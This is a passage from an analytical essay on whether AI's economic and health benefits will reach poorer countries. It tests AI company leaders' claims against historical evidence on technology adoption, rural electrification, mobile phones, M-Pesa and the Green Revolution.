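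These surveys are still evidence against the claim that people in poorer countries reject what the companies are offering. Many may have good reasons for hope. Someone who lives hours from a doctor has more to gain from a competent medical chatbot than someone with a clinic nearby, even if no company has ever shown her in an advertisement. But people can hope for a technology without accepting a particular company's terms. The Indians who campaigned against Free Basics wanted other Indians to have the internet, but objected to Facebook deciding which parts of it would be free.

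## How benefits are assumed to spread

AI company leaders describe five ways AI could benefit people who can't pay much for it or never use it. Prices could fall, companies could offer free versions, AI could make discoveries that help everyone, governments could make better decisions, and governments could redistribute some of the money AI generates. Each depends on different conditions, so a company can be right about one and wrong about another.

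### Five routes

OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) describes falling prices as part of a cycle. Sarah Friar of OpenAI writes that better AI "drives broader adoption", that adoption supports more investment, and that investment makes AI better and more efficient. The day before, OpenAI had cut the price of one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80%, which lets a developer with a fixed budget use five times as much of it. Developers pay these prices, so other people gain only if developers pass on the saving or build something they couldn't afford to build before, and people without a phone or an internet connection gain nothing directly.

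Zuckerberg expects the benefits of AI to spread mainly through free versions, which he says "will be accessible to billions of people". Meta says its auction of extra computing power will direct capacity to "whatever people collectively find most valuable", but bids depend on people's money as well as their needs. Anyone outbid would have to rely on the free version, and on Meta to keep it good when paying customers want the same chips.

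Discoveries made with AI can help people who never use it, such as a patient who takes a drug without knowing that AI designed it. Amodei expects new energy technology, transport drones and building materials to "simply permeate the world naturally", as mobile phones did in sub-Saharan Africa. Tadepalli (2026), in *Six takes on AI and global development*, also expects most of AI's effect to come through such products. For example, agricultural research is concentrated on American crops and conditions, and AI might make research for poorer countries cheap enough to be worth doing.

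Amodei's "AI finance ministers and central bankers" are meant to spread AI's benefits by improving government. He also imagines an AI whose job is to give people "everything you're legally entitled to", including health benefits and social security. This could help a great deal in a country where confusing forms keep people from claiming benefits, but it would do less in one that offers few.

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) is about redistribution and introduces a policy paper on superintelligence that the company published in April. According to Fortune (2026), the paper proposes higher taxes on capital gains, lower taxes on wages and a public wealth fund to give citizens "a stake in AI-driven economic growth". The Decoder explains that the fund would pay proceeds from AI directly to citizens. The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund*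 (2026) reports that the paper also proposes safety nets that expand automatically.

OpenAI calls these ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" and has offered research grants to people who develop them. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age is a Policymercial* objects that the fund's mechanisms are vague and that the company wants governments to pay for its expansion, partly by subsidising access to AI. A subsidy would bring OpenAI revenue, but it could still be good policy, as when governments buy vaccines from drug companies for people who couldn't afford them. Amodei is less sure that redistribution would be enough, and suspects that a universal basic income would be "only a small part of a solution".

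### A simple model

The terms *adoption lag* and *penetration* make it possible to compare these routes. Suppose a technology reaches a country *L* years after its invention. From then on, the average yearly benefit per person is

$$B = V \times P \times s$$

where *V* is the yearly value to somebody who uses the technology fully, *P* is penetration, here written as a fraction of full use, and *s* is the share of the gain that users keep after paying for it. Before year *L*, the benefit is zero.

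Falling prices raise both *P* and *s*, while free versions mainly raise *P*. Discoveries raise *V* or create new technologies, each with its own *V*. Better government can shorten *L*, and it can raise *P* by supplying what people need alongside the technology, such as clinics and electricity. Redistribution adds to people's income whether or not they use the technology, so the formula does not include it.

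Here is an invented example with two technologies, each worth $100 a year to a full user, who keeps 90% of the gain.

| Technology and country | Adoption lag | Penetration | Yearly benefit per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older technology, rich country | 10 years | 80% | $72 |
| Older technology, poor country | 60 years | 60% | $54 |
| Newer technology, rich country | 2 years | 80% | $72 |
| Newer technology, poor country | 5 years | 20% | $18 |

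The older technology reaches the poor country 50 years later than the rich one, while the newer technology reaches it only three years later. Yet once both countries have the technology, the gap between them is larger for the newer one, at $54 a year compared with $18 for the older.

The shorter wait still helps people in the poor country. Sixty years after each invention, the total gap is larger for the older technology, at $3,600 per person compared with about $3,200, because people in the poor country went without it for so long. After that, the newer technology's gap grows three times as fast, and its total is larger from year 72 on. A company that brings AI to poor countries quickly therefore deserves credit, but speed of arrival is a poor measure of how equally people will benefit.

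### Two centuries of faster arrival and unequal use

*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) found the same pattern in historical data. It covers 25 technologies in 139 countries, from the mechanical spindles of 1779 to the internet, which it dates to 1983.

Records rarely give the date when a technology first reached a country, so Comin and Mestieri inferred it from how use grew. For most technologies, use follows a similar curve that climbs steeply at first and then flattens. If a country started late, its curve has the same shape but lies further to the right, and the size of that shift gives the adoption lag. If a country uses the technology less intensively, its curve lies lower, and the size of that drop gives the penetration. The method also adjusts for the size of each country's economy.

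The table shows some of the results. Its averages cover every country with a usable estimate, including Western ones. Its last column converts the published logarithms into percentages.

| Technology | Invention | Average adoption lag | Average penetration (Western average = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spindles | 1779 | 130 years | 83% |
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 110 years | 75% |
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 years | 34% |
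| Cars | 1885 | 36 years | 27% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years | 55% |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 years | 48% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years | 47% |

Delays in adopting new technologies shrank everywhere, and they shrank faster outside the West. Comin (2016) notes that mobile phones and the internet arrived in rich and poor countries within very few years. But the gap in how intensively Western and non-Western countries used new technologies widened. The fitted trend implies that non-Western countries used a technology from 1820 about 55% as intensively as Western ones, but a technology from 1983 only about 24% as intensively.

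That trend is only a rough guide to any single technology, because it accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in penetration outside the West. In the table, the internet does better than the car, although it is a century newer. Comin and Mestieri considered whether the gap opened once, around 1860, and then stopped growing, but a steady decline fitted the data better. A steady decline would suggest that AI will spread less evenly than the internet, whereas a single break in the nineteenth century would not.

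Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that of the rest of the world in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000, so the ratio grew by a factor of 3.9. When Comin and Mestieri put their estimated lags and penetration into a model of economic growth, the ratio grew by a factor of 2.95, or about 75% of the actual increase. Without the divergence in penetration, the model's ratio would have been almost the same in 2000 as in 1820.

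One objection is that people in poor countries use less technology because they are poor, which would make low penetration a result of the income gap and not its cause. Comin and Mestieri partly addressed this by letting demand for technology rise faster than income, and the share they could account for fell only to 67%. A remaining weakness is that only 1,189 of the 1,841 combinations of country and technology produced plausible and precise estimates. They also don't try to explain why penetration diverged, which one would most need to know to apply their result to AI.

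AI could do better than earlier technologies because it needs fewer new complementary inputs. A car needs roads and fuel, but a chatbot can run on a phone people already own. AI could also replace a scarce input, such as by giving advice where there is no agricultural adviser. But a correct diagnosis does little for a patient who can't get the medicine, so *V* may be lower in a poor country even if everyone there has the app.

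### How much innovators keep

Better evidence for the companies' optimism comes from the economist William Nordhaus, who estimated how much of the gain from new technology goes to the businesses that introduce it. *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), a summary of his work from the National Bureau of Economic Research, puts the share at about 2.2% for American business outside farming since the Second World War.

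Nordhaus estimated that innovators capture about 7% of the gain in the first year, and that their extra profits then shrink by 20% a year as competitors imitate them, patents expire and better products arrive. At that rate, the innovator's share is 5.6% in the second year and below 1% by the tenth. Society keeps benefiting after that, which is why the innovator's share over the whole life of an innovation is so small.

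If AI follows this pattern, *s* will be close to 1, and even very rich AI companies will have kept only a small part of the value they created. Brave New Coin's *OpenAI Calls for New Deal-Scale Policy Overhaul to Prepare America for Superintelligence* puts OpenAI's value at $852 billion. If all of that were extra profit from innovation, and 2.2% of the total gain, everybody else would gain about $38 trillion. A high valuation therefore doesn't prove that users are getting a bad deal.

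But 2.2% is an average across different industries. Drug makers with strong patents may keep a large fraction of the gain, and AI companies expect some of AI's greatest benefits to come from drugs. Nordhaus also counted only profits above the normal return on investment. AI needs enormous investment in data centres, and customers have to cover the normal return on that too. He thought investors in the 1990s had overestimated how much of the gain internet and computer companies could keep. AI investors may be making the same mistake, in which case more of the gain would go to users.

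The estimate also doesn't show how the other 98% is divided. It could go to consumers through lower prices, or to a firm that replaces its call centre with software and keeps its prices the same. Nearly all of it could go to people in rich countries. Nordhaus's finding is compatible with Comin and Mestieri's, because innovators and poor countries can both end up with very little.

### Growth of 20% a year

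Amodei's "dream scenario" for the developing world is growth of 20% a year. He writes that this would raise sub-Saharan Africa's GDP per head from about $2,000 to China's current level in five to ten years.

| Growth of the economy | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% a year, constant population | $5,000 | $12,400 |
| 20% a year, population growing 2.5% a year | $4,400 | $9,700 |
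| 10% a year, constant population | $3,200 | $5,200 |

Amodei claims that 20% annual GDP growth would bring Africa to China's GDP per head, which was about $13,000 in 2024, in five to ten years. Ten years is roughly right if Africa's population stays the same, but five is far too short. The 20% refers to total GDP, and Africa's population is growing by around 2.5% a year, so reaching $13,000 per head would take about 12 years.

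He also writes that the same growth would raise "much of the rest of the developing world" above the current American level, which he gives as $75,000. Ten years of 20% growth multiplies income by 6.2, so a country would have to start at about $12,100 to reach that level. China and Mexico might do so, but India, at under $3,000, would end up below $20,000.

The growth rate in Amodei's scenario has little precedent. He cites several East Asian economies that grew by about 10% a year in the late twentieth century, and his scenario doubles that, with half of the growth coming from better economic decisions made with AI's help and half from the spread of new technologies. But the East Asian economies got their 10% from good policy and imported technology together, so expecting 10% from each is generous.

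A few small oil producers have grown faster than the rate Amodei describes. Equatorial Guinea averaged well over 20% a year for about a decade after its oil boom began in the mid-1990s, but in 2006 most of its people still lived below the national poverty line. Even if AI produced the growth Amodei describes, many people could see little of the money.

Readers should treat the five-year estimate for reaching China's level as an arithmetical mistake, and ten years as about the best that Amodei's own assumptions allow. The scenario isn't dishonest, since he says plainly that it won't happen by default.

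### Half of the health benefits

Amodei is more confident about medicine. He guesses that "maybe 50%" of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years of powerful AI. He doesn't say how to measure that share, but the record of earlier medicines gives some idea of what reaching it would require.

Combination therapy for HIV began saving lives in rich countries in 1996, but by 2003 only about 2% of Africans who needed the drugs were getting them. One obstacle was the price, which was over $10,000 a year until 2001, when Cipla, an Indian manufacturer, offered a version for about $350. Even that was too much for most patients and their governments, and treatment expanded mainly after foreign donors began paying for drugs and clinics. It took until about 2016 for half of the people living with HIV worldwide to receive treatment, partly because doctors had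 earlier reserved it for sicker patients.

In this case, falling prices worked only when combined with redistribution. Patients also needed tests, nurses and a reliable supply of pills for the rest of their lives, and a cheaper drug provides none of these.

Vaccines need less follow-up, but they have often spread slowly too. In 2000, the United States began giving infants a new vaccine against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of pneumonia. It took about 20 years for the full course to reach half of the world's infants.

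Covid vaccines arrived much more quickly. Ghana received its first doses from COVAX, the international vaccine-sharing scheme, less than three months after Britain began vaccinating in December 2020. But by the end of 2022, only about a quarter of people in low-income countries had received at least one dose, compared with more than three-quarters in rich countries. Low-income countries have young populations, and many people there had already been infected, so some had less reason to want the vaccine. Still, Covid vaccines are a clear example of a technology that reached poorer countries quickly but reached only a minority of people in the poorest ones.

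Smallpox is the most encouraging precedent. The World Health Organization intensified its eradication campaign in 1967, and the last natural case occurred ten years later. Amodei cites smallpox as proof that campaigns can reach everyone, and hopes AI will produce equally simple tools, such as a malaria vaccine that people need only once. The campaign fits his timetable, but the vaccine dated from 1796, so people had waited more than 170 years for governments to organise and fund the campaign.

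Amodei's ten-year timetable also leaves little time for distribution, because it starts when powerful AI arrives, not when a drug is ready. He expects AI to take five to ten years to make its medical discoveries, so a drug approved in the eighth year would have only two years to reach the poorest countries. Half in ten years is therefore believable for a single-dose vaccine that comes early and that donors are ready to pay for. For treatments that need regular care, it would be much faster than anything in the HIV record.

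### Who uses AI so far

AI is available almost everywhere, but people in some countries use it much more than people in others. In September 2025, Anthropic published an index that divides each country's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population. Like the representation ratio *R* for advertisements, the index equals 1 when the two shares match.

| Country | Claude use relative to working-age population |
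|---|---|
| Singapore | 4.6 |
| Canada | 2.9 |
| Indonesia | 0.36 |
| India | 0.27 |
| Nigeria | 0.2 |

On average, a working-age person in Singapore was using Claude about 23 times as much as one in Nigeria. National totals can be misleading. India accounted for 5.8% of all Claude use in November 2025, second only to the United States, but it has a very large population, and Anthropic describes adoption there as concentrated.

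The gap in use between countries has been widening. The 20 countries with the highest use per person accounted for 48% of population-adjusted use in a later edition of Anthropic's data, up from 45% in the previous one, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*. Within the United States the gap was narrowing, and Anthropic estimated in January 2026 that use per person could be equal across the states in two to five years if the trend continued. This fits the idea that complementary inputs decide how evenly a technology spreads, since American states share a language, a currency and good networks.

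People in countries with low use of Claude more often hand over a whole task, while those in countries with high use more often work through it with the model. Axios' *Anthropic data shows uneven AI adoption* (2025) reports that researchers thought it too early to tell what this means for jobs. If working alongside AI teaches people more than delegating to it, early users could pull further ahead.

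These figures cover one company's product, and Claude may be especially popular with programmers and people who can pay. They wouldn't include the free subscriptions that OpenAI and Google have offered in India. It is also too early to tell whether low use in Nigeria reflects a lasting gap in penetration or only a lag, because the two look the same early in a technology's spread. Comin and Mestieri could separate them because they had decades of data for most technologies, but ChatGPT is only four years old.

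### Whether poorer countries can still catch up

All five routes assume that people in poorer countries will gain something. The model makes the same assumption, because *B* can't fall below zero. The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argue in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (2021) that AI could instead leave whole countries worse off by reducing demand for what they sell, mainly labour and natural resources.

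Their simplest case is a country that lives by exporting a raw material. Rich countries combine the material with skilled labour to make everything else, and the exporter's income is the material's share of world output. Suppose that output is 100 and the share is 20%, so the exporter earns 20. AI then helps manufacturers to use less of the material. Output rises to 110, but the material's share falls to 15%, and the exporter now earns 16.5. The world is 10% richer, and the exporter is 17.5% poorer without having done anything differently. (The numbers are invented.)

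The same can happen to a country that exports cheap labour, by sewing clothes or answering customers' calls. Korinek and Stiglitz expect some countries, such as China, to be among the winners because their economies have already shifted away from such work. For others, AI could stop or reverse their progress in catching up with rich countries. Korinek and Stiglitz wrote before ChatGPT and stressed how uncertain the effects were, so this is more a warning than a forecast. Amodei partly agrees, calling automation a challenge for countries that haven't yet industrialised, but he leaves the solution to economists and policymakers.

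Tadepalli, a former development economist who now works on AI safety, agrees that growth through exports such as call centres is "dead", but sees another way for poor countries to catch up. In a model by Rafael Latham-Proenca, a country grows by importing machines with built-in AI, such as self-driving tractors and warehouse robots. Educating a workforce takes decades, while a government can import tractors within months. This is the best argument that poor countries could grow faster than East Asia did.

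Poor countries would probably have to borrow to buy the machines, though. Tadepalli expects investment in AI to push up interest rates around the world, which would make the machines harder to afford and could force governments that already struggle with debt to default. The gains would also go first to the machines' owners. When countries grew by making textiles, much of the new income went to workers as wages, so the gains spread without much help from the state. If robots did the work, a government would have to tax their owners and pay everybody else, and Tadepalli doubts that many governments in poor countries would do so. Tadepalli claims no special insight into any of this.

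Redistribution therefore matters most in the countries where it is hardest to arrange. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that a government can compensate its own citizens when a technology harms them, but there is no system for compensating people across borders. They propose global tax rules that would let countries tax digital business within their borders. OpenAI's wealth fund, as Brave New Coin describes it, would belong to American citizens, with AI companies supplying some of the initial money. A call-centre worker in Manila who lost her job to an American company's AI would get nothing from the fund.

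## Electricity, mobile phones and the Green Revolution as precedents

When company leaders explain why AI will spread, they tend to compare it with technologies readers already value. OpenAI's June 2026 essay opens with electricity reaching a rural American town. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei points to mobile phones in sub-Saharan Africa and hopes for a second Green Revolution, the first being the spread of new crop varieties that raised harvests in poor countries from the 1960s. All three made enormous numbers of people better off, but the essays say little about who paid to reach people whom companies had no commercial reason to serve.

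### Power for American farms

Altman and Pachocki describe the 1920s, "before power lines arrived", when people hauled water and washed clothes by hand. They concede that many of the benefits "reached people unevenly" and add that ordinary life changed "as access spread", but they don't mention who built the power lines or paid for them.

In towns, somebody usually supplied electricity for profit. Private utilities connected many small towns in the 1920s, and some towns ran their own power plants. But in 1935 only a little over a tenth of American farms had electricity, compared with more than four-fifths of homes in cities and towns.

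Utilities stopped at the edge of town because rural lines had too few customers to cover their cost. A line could cost $2,000 a mile and pass only three farms, or about $670 per customer. If each farm paid $4 a month, its bills would take 14 years to cover its share of the line, even if the electricity cost nothing and the utility paid no interest. With 50 customers on the same mile, the cost would be $40 each. Utilities also assumed farmers wanted power only for lights. They often asked farmers to pay for the line in advance, which few could do after years of low crop prices.

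President Franklin Roosevelt set up the Rural Electrification Administration (REA) in May 1935 to lend money for rural power lines. Most of the loans went to cooperatives formed by farmers, who typically paid a $5 membership fee, although the REA had expected utilities to do much of the borrowing. The REA lent a cooperative the whole cost of its lines, at about 3% interest over 20 years or more, and helped families wire their homes. Its engineers standardised the lines, which brought the cost below $1,000 a mile. Some utilities responded by running "spite lines" to the best customers in areas where a cooperative planned to build.

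The farmers who used the electricity also signed up their neighbours, helped decide where the lines went and owned the organisation that ran them. No user in the AI essays has a comparable role.

*Flip the Switch*, Carl Kitchens and Price Fishback's study of the REA, reports that the number of farm homes with electricity doubled within five years. It took much longer to reach everyone. The share of farm households with power rose from less than 10% in 1930 to nearly 100% in 1960, according to Lewis and Severnini's *Short- and long-run impacts of rural electrification* (2020). A family a few miles outside a town like the one in OpenAI's essay could therefore have waited decades longer than the townspeople. Private utilities also built some of the later rural lines, so the expansion was not entirely the REA's work.

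Kitchens and Fishback compared changes within counties during the 1930s and found that REA loans increased crop output and productivity and helped prevent falls in land values. Lewis and Severnini found that electrification raised farm employment, farm population and property values in the short run, but did little for the rest of the local economy. Counties that got power early grew faster for decades, even after the whole country had electricity.

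Lewis and Severnini also estimated that the benefits exceeded the costs even in sparsely populated areas, so the lines were worth building even though utilities had declined to build them. Utilities may have declined partly because they could bill a farmer for electricity but not for the increase in the value of the farm. They may also have overestimated the costs, since the REA built cheaper lines.

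### Who waited longest

Rising land values do not help farmers who rent. In the early 1930s, more than three-quarters of Black farmers in the South were tenants or sharecroppers, who farmed someone else's land in return for part of the crop. A sharecropper needed the landlord's permission to wire a cabin, and the landlord had little reason to pay for it. Many white farmers were also tenants, so tenancy explains only part of Black farmers' disadvantage. White farmers also ran most southern cooperatives, and southern states prevented most Black people from voting.

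Neither study can show how much longer Black families waited for electricity, because both compare counties, not the households within them. The figure of nearly 100% by 1960 also leaves out families who gave up farming before the line reached them, because it covers only households that were still farming. The number of farms run by Black southerners fell from about 880,000 in 1930 to about 270,000 in 1959.

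Electricity also does less for people who can't afford appliances. Masselus and co-authors (2024) returned to rural Rwanda years after the grid arrived and found households using about as little electricity in 2022 as in 2013. Most used it for lighting and charging phones. Only 23% owned an electric appliance other than a lamp, phone or radio, and the researchers saw no sign that electricity had led people to start many new businesses.

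In *Studies show rural electrification has little near-term economic impact*, Auth accepts that programmes in India and Kenya produced small economic gains at first, but argues from the American case that large gains come later. Nine years in Rwanda isn't long enough to rule that out. But many American farm owners also had land to borrow against, machinery, and roads to a market, and the REA helped them with the wiring. Rwandan households won't necessarily gain any of these advantages with more time.

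### The figures in OpenAI's essay

Altman and Pachocki write that by the end of the twentieth century, average lifespan had increased by "about 23 years" and average income, after inflation, by "about 50% or so". They give no source or starting year, but the context implies the 1920s.

Official estimates put American life expectancy at birth at 54.1 years in 1920 and 76.8 in 2000, a gain of nearly 23 years. However, 1920 was an unusually bad year, with a late wave of the influenza pandemic. Starting from any other year in that decade gives a gain of 16 to about 20 years. The early estimates are also rough because they cover only the states that then kept adequate death records.

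The income figure is far too low. Bureau of Economic Analysis data show that output per person, adjusted for inflation, rose roughly 400% between 1929, when the series begins, and 2000. Disposable income grew somewhat less, but still several-fold. The correct figure would have better supported the essay's optimism about technology.

It is harder to say how much of either gain came from electricity. Altman and Pachocki credit healthcare, sanitation and better living standards for the gains, and say that electrification and related technologies enabled or sped up many of these advances. That is reasonable, since hospitals and pumping stations need power. But much of the increase in lifespan came from clean water, vaccination and antibiotics, and city governments built most of the waterworks. So the century's gains are also a poor example of a technology spreading without public money.

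### How phones spread through sub-Saharan Africa

Amodei writes that mobile phones "quickly permeated sub-Saharan Africa via market mechanisms", with no need for philanthropy, and he offers this as a reason to expect other technologies to spread the same way.

For basic phones he is mostly right. In 1999 the Kenyan operator Safaricom forecast that Kenya would have three million mobile subscribers by 2020. According to Boston Review, Safaricom alone had passed 13 million about a decade later. African subscriptions grew from 16 million in 2000 to 376 million in 2008, about 48% a year. Some people had more than one subscription, so fewer than 376 million people had phones, but many others borrowed one. Phones spread this quickly even though the cheapest one in Kenya cost half the average monthly income, and in Niger it cost as much as five days' millet for a family of five.

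Phones were easier to sell than electricity because one tower could serve everyone for miles around, whereas each farm needed its own stretch of wire. Prepaid airtime also let people buy a few minutes at a time, so an operator could make money from customers with irregular incomes and no bank account.

Governments still had to let companies compete. When Nigeria auctioned mobile licences in 2001, it had about half a million working telephone lines for more than 120 million people. By 2009 it had over 70 million active mobile lines. Ethiopia kept a state monopoly until 2022. In 2010 it had about eight mobile subscriptions per 100 people, while Kenya had about 60. Ethiopia was also poorer and more rural than Kenya, but the gap was so large that the monopoly very likely contributed to it.

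Public money played a smaller part in the spread of mobile phones. The British government's development investor and the World Bank's private-sector arm both invested in Celtel, an early operator in several African countries, and the Kenyan state owned most of Safaricom until 2008. Mobile phones therefore didn't spread through markets alone, but these investments were mostly commercial, so they don't refute Amodei's point about philanthropy.

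Mobile phones still haven't reached everyone, a quarter of a century after the boom began. ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 57% of people aged ten and over in low-income countries own one.

### Coverage without use

A person can't use a personal AI agent on a phone that only makes calls and sends texts, so mobile internet is a better precedent for AI than the basic phone. It has spread much less evenly. GSMA, the trade association for mobile operators, reports in *Africa’s Digital Progress Accelerates, but 64% Usage Gap Shows Next Challenge* (2026) that broadband networks cover 92% of Africa's population, but only 28% use mobile internet on their own device. The *usage gap* is the 64% who live within reach of a network but don't use it. It includes children, and about 40% of Africans are under 15, so the gap among adults would be smaller.

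TelecomLead's *Africa Mobile Internet Usage Gap Widens* reports that the share of Africans living outside network coverage fell from 41% to 9% between 2015 and 2024. Over the same period, the usage gap, the share who have coverage but don't use mobile internet, widened by nearly 20 percentage points to 64%. Those figures imply that coverage rose from 59% to 91% of the population, while use rose only from around 15% to 27%. In the general model of spread, mobile internet had a short adoption lag followed by low penetration.

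Women are less likely than men to own a mobile phone or use mobile internet. GSMA's *The Mobile Gender Gap Report 2026* (2026) gives the share of women who do each, and how much less likely they are to do so than men.

| Adults in sub-Saharan Africa, 2025 | Women | Men (calculated) | How much less likely women are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own a mobile phone | 72% | 80% | 10% |
| Use mobile internet | 35% | 47% | 26% |

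Both gaps have narrowed since 2017, when 23% of women in the region used mobile internet. Yet the number of women there who don't use it rose from 211 million to 226 million, because the female population grew by more than the number of women using it. Faster progress is possible, as in South Asia, where the share of women using mobile internet tripled from 17% to 51% over the same eight years.

Price is the main obstacle. GSMA (2026) reports that at the end of 2025, the cheapest internet-enabled handset cost the poorest fifth of people in sub-Saharan Africa 76% of their average monthly income. The ITU puts the median price of a basic mobile data package at 6.1% of average income in the least developed countries, compared with 1.2% worldwide.

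Amodei's general answer to problems of price is that markets are good at making valuable technologies cheaper. In a footnote about inequality within countries, he observes that mobile phones were once for the rich but that "most people have phones of similar quality" today. This is roughly true in rich countries, which he mainly has in mind, but in Africa only 24% of people owned a smartphone in 2024.

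Phone prices have recently risen, partly because AI data centres use the same kinds of memory chips as phones. GSMA reports that the price of memory more than doubled in the six months to early 2026, then rose by another 80–90% in the second quarter. Memory therefore cost at least 3.6 times as much as it had nine months earlier. Before the increase, GSMA had estimated that almost 1.6 billion people who live within coverage could afford a $30 smartphone. It now considers that price out of reach.

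OpenAI's argument from falling prices is about the price of AI. A model can become 80% cheaper in the same year that the phone needed to use it becomes more expensive, partly because companies are buying chips to run the model. The chip shortage may be temporary, since chipmakers will probably build more factories, but it still hurts people who were about to buy their first smartphone in 2026.

Many governments make phones more expensive. Only nine of the 54 African countries that GSMA assessed charge neither import duties nor special taxes on handsets. South Africa removed a 9% tax on cheap smartphones in April 2025, and monthly sales of entry-level models rose from about 250,000 in March 2025 to 460,000 in February 2026. GSMA's comparison is weak evidence of the tax's effect, and its members sell mobile service and would profit from lower taxes. Some customers probably delayed buying in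 March because they knew the tax was about to end, and a price cut of about 8% is unlikely to have almost doubled sales by itself. Still, removing the tax plausibly raised sales. The public action in this case is removing a tax, which supporters of markets would endorse.

### What M-Pesa did for poor households

The best evidence that phones reduced poverty comes from M-Pesa, a service that Safaricom launched in 2007. It lets Kenyans store money on a phone and send it by text message, without a bank account or a smartphone. In *The long-run poverty and gender impacts of mobile money* (2016), Suri and Jack estimated that access to M-Pesa had lifted 194,000 households, or 2% of all households in Kenya, out of poverty.

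Suri and Jack compared households that gained many M-Pesa agents nearby with households that gained few. M-Pesa had larger effects on households headed by women. MIT News reports an estimate that it led 185,000 women to move from farming into business or retail work. Exactly why M-Pesa had these effects remains unclear. One likely reason is that a family whose harvest fails can quickly get money from relatives elsewhere. Women may also find it easier to save when the money is on their own phones.

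Both totals are national estimates based on a sample of households, so they are less precise than they look. The economist Milford Bateman and co-authors objected in 2019 that the study overlooked rising household debt and the new small businesses that failed or took customers from existing ones. That criticism weakens the claim about women's businesses more than it weakens the finding that people consumed more.

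M-Pesa lifted 2% of Kenya's households out of poverty, which is a great achievement for a payment service, but nearly every household in the country came to use it. AI could spread as widely and still leave most poor people in poverty.

M-Pesa also had more public help than Amodei's remark about philanthropy suggests. Britain's aid department gave Vodafone, which part-owned Safaricom, nearly £1 million to develop and test the idea, and Vodafone matched it. Kenya's central bank could have blocked the launch, but it let Safaricom offer the service without a banking licence, on condition that the company kept customers' money in trust at commercial banks.

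Shopkeepers working as agents made M-PESA, Kenya's mobile money service, work day to day. CGAP's *Why Does M-PESA Lift Kenyans Out of Poverty?* credits much of its success to these 110,000 agents, who exchange cash for phone credit and back again and outnumber the country's cash machines 40 to 1. A concept video about mobile money could easily show a son in Nairobi sending money from his phone and his mother smiling in her village, but leave out the agent who hands her the cash.

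Even researchers who are enthusiastic about mobile phones doubt that phones alone are enough for economic development. Aker and Mbiti, in *Mobile Phones and Economic Development in Africa*, found benefits for farming and labour markets in some countries but concluded that phones can't be a "silver bullet". A farmer who learns by phone that grain prices are higher in the next town still needs a road to get there.

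### Seeds from public breeders

Amodei expects "an AI-driven second Green Revolution" to improve crops and help close the gap between rich and poor countries. He mentions the fertilisers, pesticides, automation and more efficient land use that raised yields in the twentieth century, but not who paid for the first Green Revolution.

Foundations and governments provided most of the money for the seeds. The Rockefeller Foundation and the Mexican government began a breeding programme in the 1940s that produced short, stiff-stemmed wheat. Ordinary wheat grew such heavy heads when given a lot of fertiliser that the plants fell over, but the new plants could hold them up. The Rockefeller and Ford foundations then helped establish the International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines, which released a similar rice in 1966. From 1971, governments, foundations and development banks funded such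 research through an international network called CGIAR.

Some of the Green Revolution's funders had political motives. Wikipedia's *Green Revolution* traces the name to a 1968 speech by William Gaud, who ran the American government's aid agency and contrasted the new farming with "a violent Red Revolution like that of the Soviets".

Private companies had little reason to breed these crops. A farmer can keep part of a wheat or rice harvest to sow the next year, or give some to a neighbour. This helps farmers, but it means a company might sell each of them the seed only once. Once the varieties existed, markets helped to spread them, since farmers bought seed and fertiliser in the hope of earning more. But governments were heavily involved at this stage too. India imported 18,000 tonnes of Mexican wheat seed in 1966, subsidised fertiliser and irrigation, and guaranteed farmers a price for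 their grain.

Gollin, Hansen and Wingender (2021), in *Two Blades of Grass*, estimated the Green Revolution's effects using differences in when and how much countries benefited, which depended partly on what they grew. They estimated that the new crop varieties raised yields by 44% between 1965 and 2010, and that farmers made further gains by changing how they used land and other inputs. By their estimates, a ten-year delay would have left income per head in the developing world 17% lower in 2010 and its population 223 million larger, with a total loss of $83 trillion.

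If the Green Revolution had never happened, income per head might be only half its current level. In *The most important economic event of the past century*, Blattman quotes the economists' warning that this figure is very uncertain and depends on a rather implausible scenario, since somebody would probably have bred better crops eventually. The estimate for a ten-year delay is more useful because it compares two histories that could both have happened. It also supports part of the companies' case, because if AI could bring forward an improvement on this scale by ten years, any unnecessary delay would do poor people serious harm.

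### Why Africa gained less

Regions differed widely from these averages. By the late 1990s, farmers were growing modern varieties on roughly four-fifths of the relevant cropland in Asia but only about a quarter in sub-Saharan Africa, according to *The Green Revolution at the End of the Twentieth Century* (Evenson and Gollin, 2001), which brought together studies of what the international research centres had achieved.

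One reason was that breeders began with wheat and rice, where they could build on decades of research, while many Africans depended on cassava, millet and sorghum. Breeders also tried at first to save time by bringing in varieties from Asia and Latin America, but many of these did badly in African soils or died of local diseases. Progress came mainly after researchers in Africa started breeding for local conditions, in the 1980s and later. Growing conditions also vary more across Africa than across the irrigated plains of northern India, so each new variety suits fewer farmers. With little irrigation and expensive fertiliser, even a suitable variety produced less than it would have in India.

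Farmers who didn't get the new seeds could end up worse off. Suppose two farmers each sell ten sacks of grain at $20 a sack, and better seeds then spread widely enough to push the price down to $16. The farmer with the new seeds harvests 14 sacks and earns $224, but the other still harvests ten and earns $160 instead of $200. (The numbers are invented and ignore the cost of fertiliser.) Anyone who buys food gains from the lower price, including poor people in cities, so the technology can do a great deal of good overall while reducing the incomes of some of the poorest farmers.

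A second Green Revolution would therefore have to differ from the first to do what Amodei hopes. The potential is large because farming employs an estimated 65–70% of Africa's workers, according to Digital Planet's *Getting Real About AI for the Bottom-of-the-Pyramid*, and yields there still lag those in Asia and the Americas. AI could make it much cheaper to breed cassava for one district's soil and diseases, which would address the main scientific reason Africa gained less from the first.

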